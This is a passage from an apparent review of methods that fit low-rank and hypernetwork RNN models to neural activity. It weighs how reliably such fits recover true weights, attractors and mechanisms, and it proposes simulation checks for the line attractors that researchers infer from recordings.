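The best test of a fitting method is a network whose dynamics are known. In *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022) introduced LINT, which fits a recurrent network with low-rank weights to recorded activity. They tested it on 512-unit networks they had trained on four tasks, using the correct rank for each.

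The fitted networks reproduced the activity well but not the individual weights, whose correlation with the true ones was only 0.39 to 0.57. Many of these differences in weights don't affect the activity. In a rank-1 network with weights W = mnᵀ/N, the activity stays in the space spanned by m and the input weights, so any part of n perpendicular to all of these has no effect. When Valente and colleagues removed such parts, the correlation rose to between 0.93 and 0.99 for three tasks, but was 0.63 for the fourth, which requires comparing two stimuli across a delay.

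They also fitted networks to subsets of units from a full-rank network trained on context-dependent decisions. Rank-1 fits still reproduced the activity well with as few as 1% of the units. This is encouraging, but the score measures agreement with the activity, and the models with false line attractors in Qian and colleagues' work also agreed well with the activity they were fitted to.

A rank-1 fit can even exclude the right mechanism. When analyzed in terms of firing rates, most of Pagan and colleagues' networks changed their selection vector between contexts, which a rank-1 network can't do. If the original network also changed its selection vector, a rank-1 fit would get the mechanism wrong even though it described the activity accurately. However, Valente and colleagues ran a stronger test of their account. They used the fitted network to identify two groups of units, then silenced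 the same units in the original network.

Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) introduced JEDI, a method that uses a second network to generate different recurrent weights for different trials or conditions. When fitted to a network trained to remember a direction, JEDI recovered the approximate ring of slow points that Driscoll and colleagues had described. This shows that it can find an attractor when one exists. Answering Qian and colleagues' objection would require testing it on a circuit that produces slow activity without an attractor.

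Another test of JEDI shows the problem of unknown inputs. Jamkhandi and colleagues drove a network with sine waves of different frequencies and fitted JEDI to its activity. At higher frequencies, the eigenvalues of the fitted weights had larger imaginary parts. They present this as recovering the network's true spectral properties, but the network's recurrent weights, and therefore their eigenvalues, were the same at every frequency. JEDI's equations contain no external input, so the fitted weights had to generate the rhythm that the sine waves had supplied.

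Information about a circuit's connections can help a model avoid false dynamics. In a simulated zebrafish circuit, *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) found that an unconstrained model replaced the input from one group of neurons to another with false recurrent dynamics in the second group. A model given a map of the connections between the groups, but not their strengths, recovered the true pattern. Recording more neurons also helps. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that reconstructions from very few neurons can differ widely from the truth, even when the circuit's equations are known.

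### Where every unit is visible

Researchers avoid this source of error when they analyse a task-trained network, because they know every weight, unit and input and can compute the Jacobian without estimating it from activity. The line in the Yelp LSTM therefore can't be a product of unobserved neurons, although the questions about its drift and its other slow modes remain.

The same error can occur when someone fits a small model to a trained network's activity and analyses that model instead of the network itself, but the analyst can then compare the fitted modes with the network's actual modes. The same kind of comparison could show how far to trust a line attractor inferred from brain recordings. One could simulate both a line attractor and a chain, record as many neurons from each as in the experiment, and check whether the fitting procedure distinguishes them.
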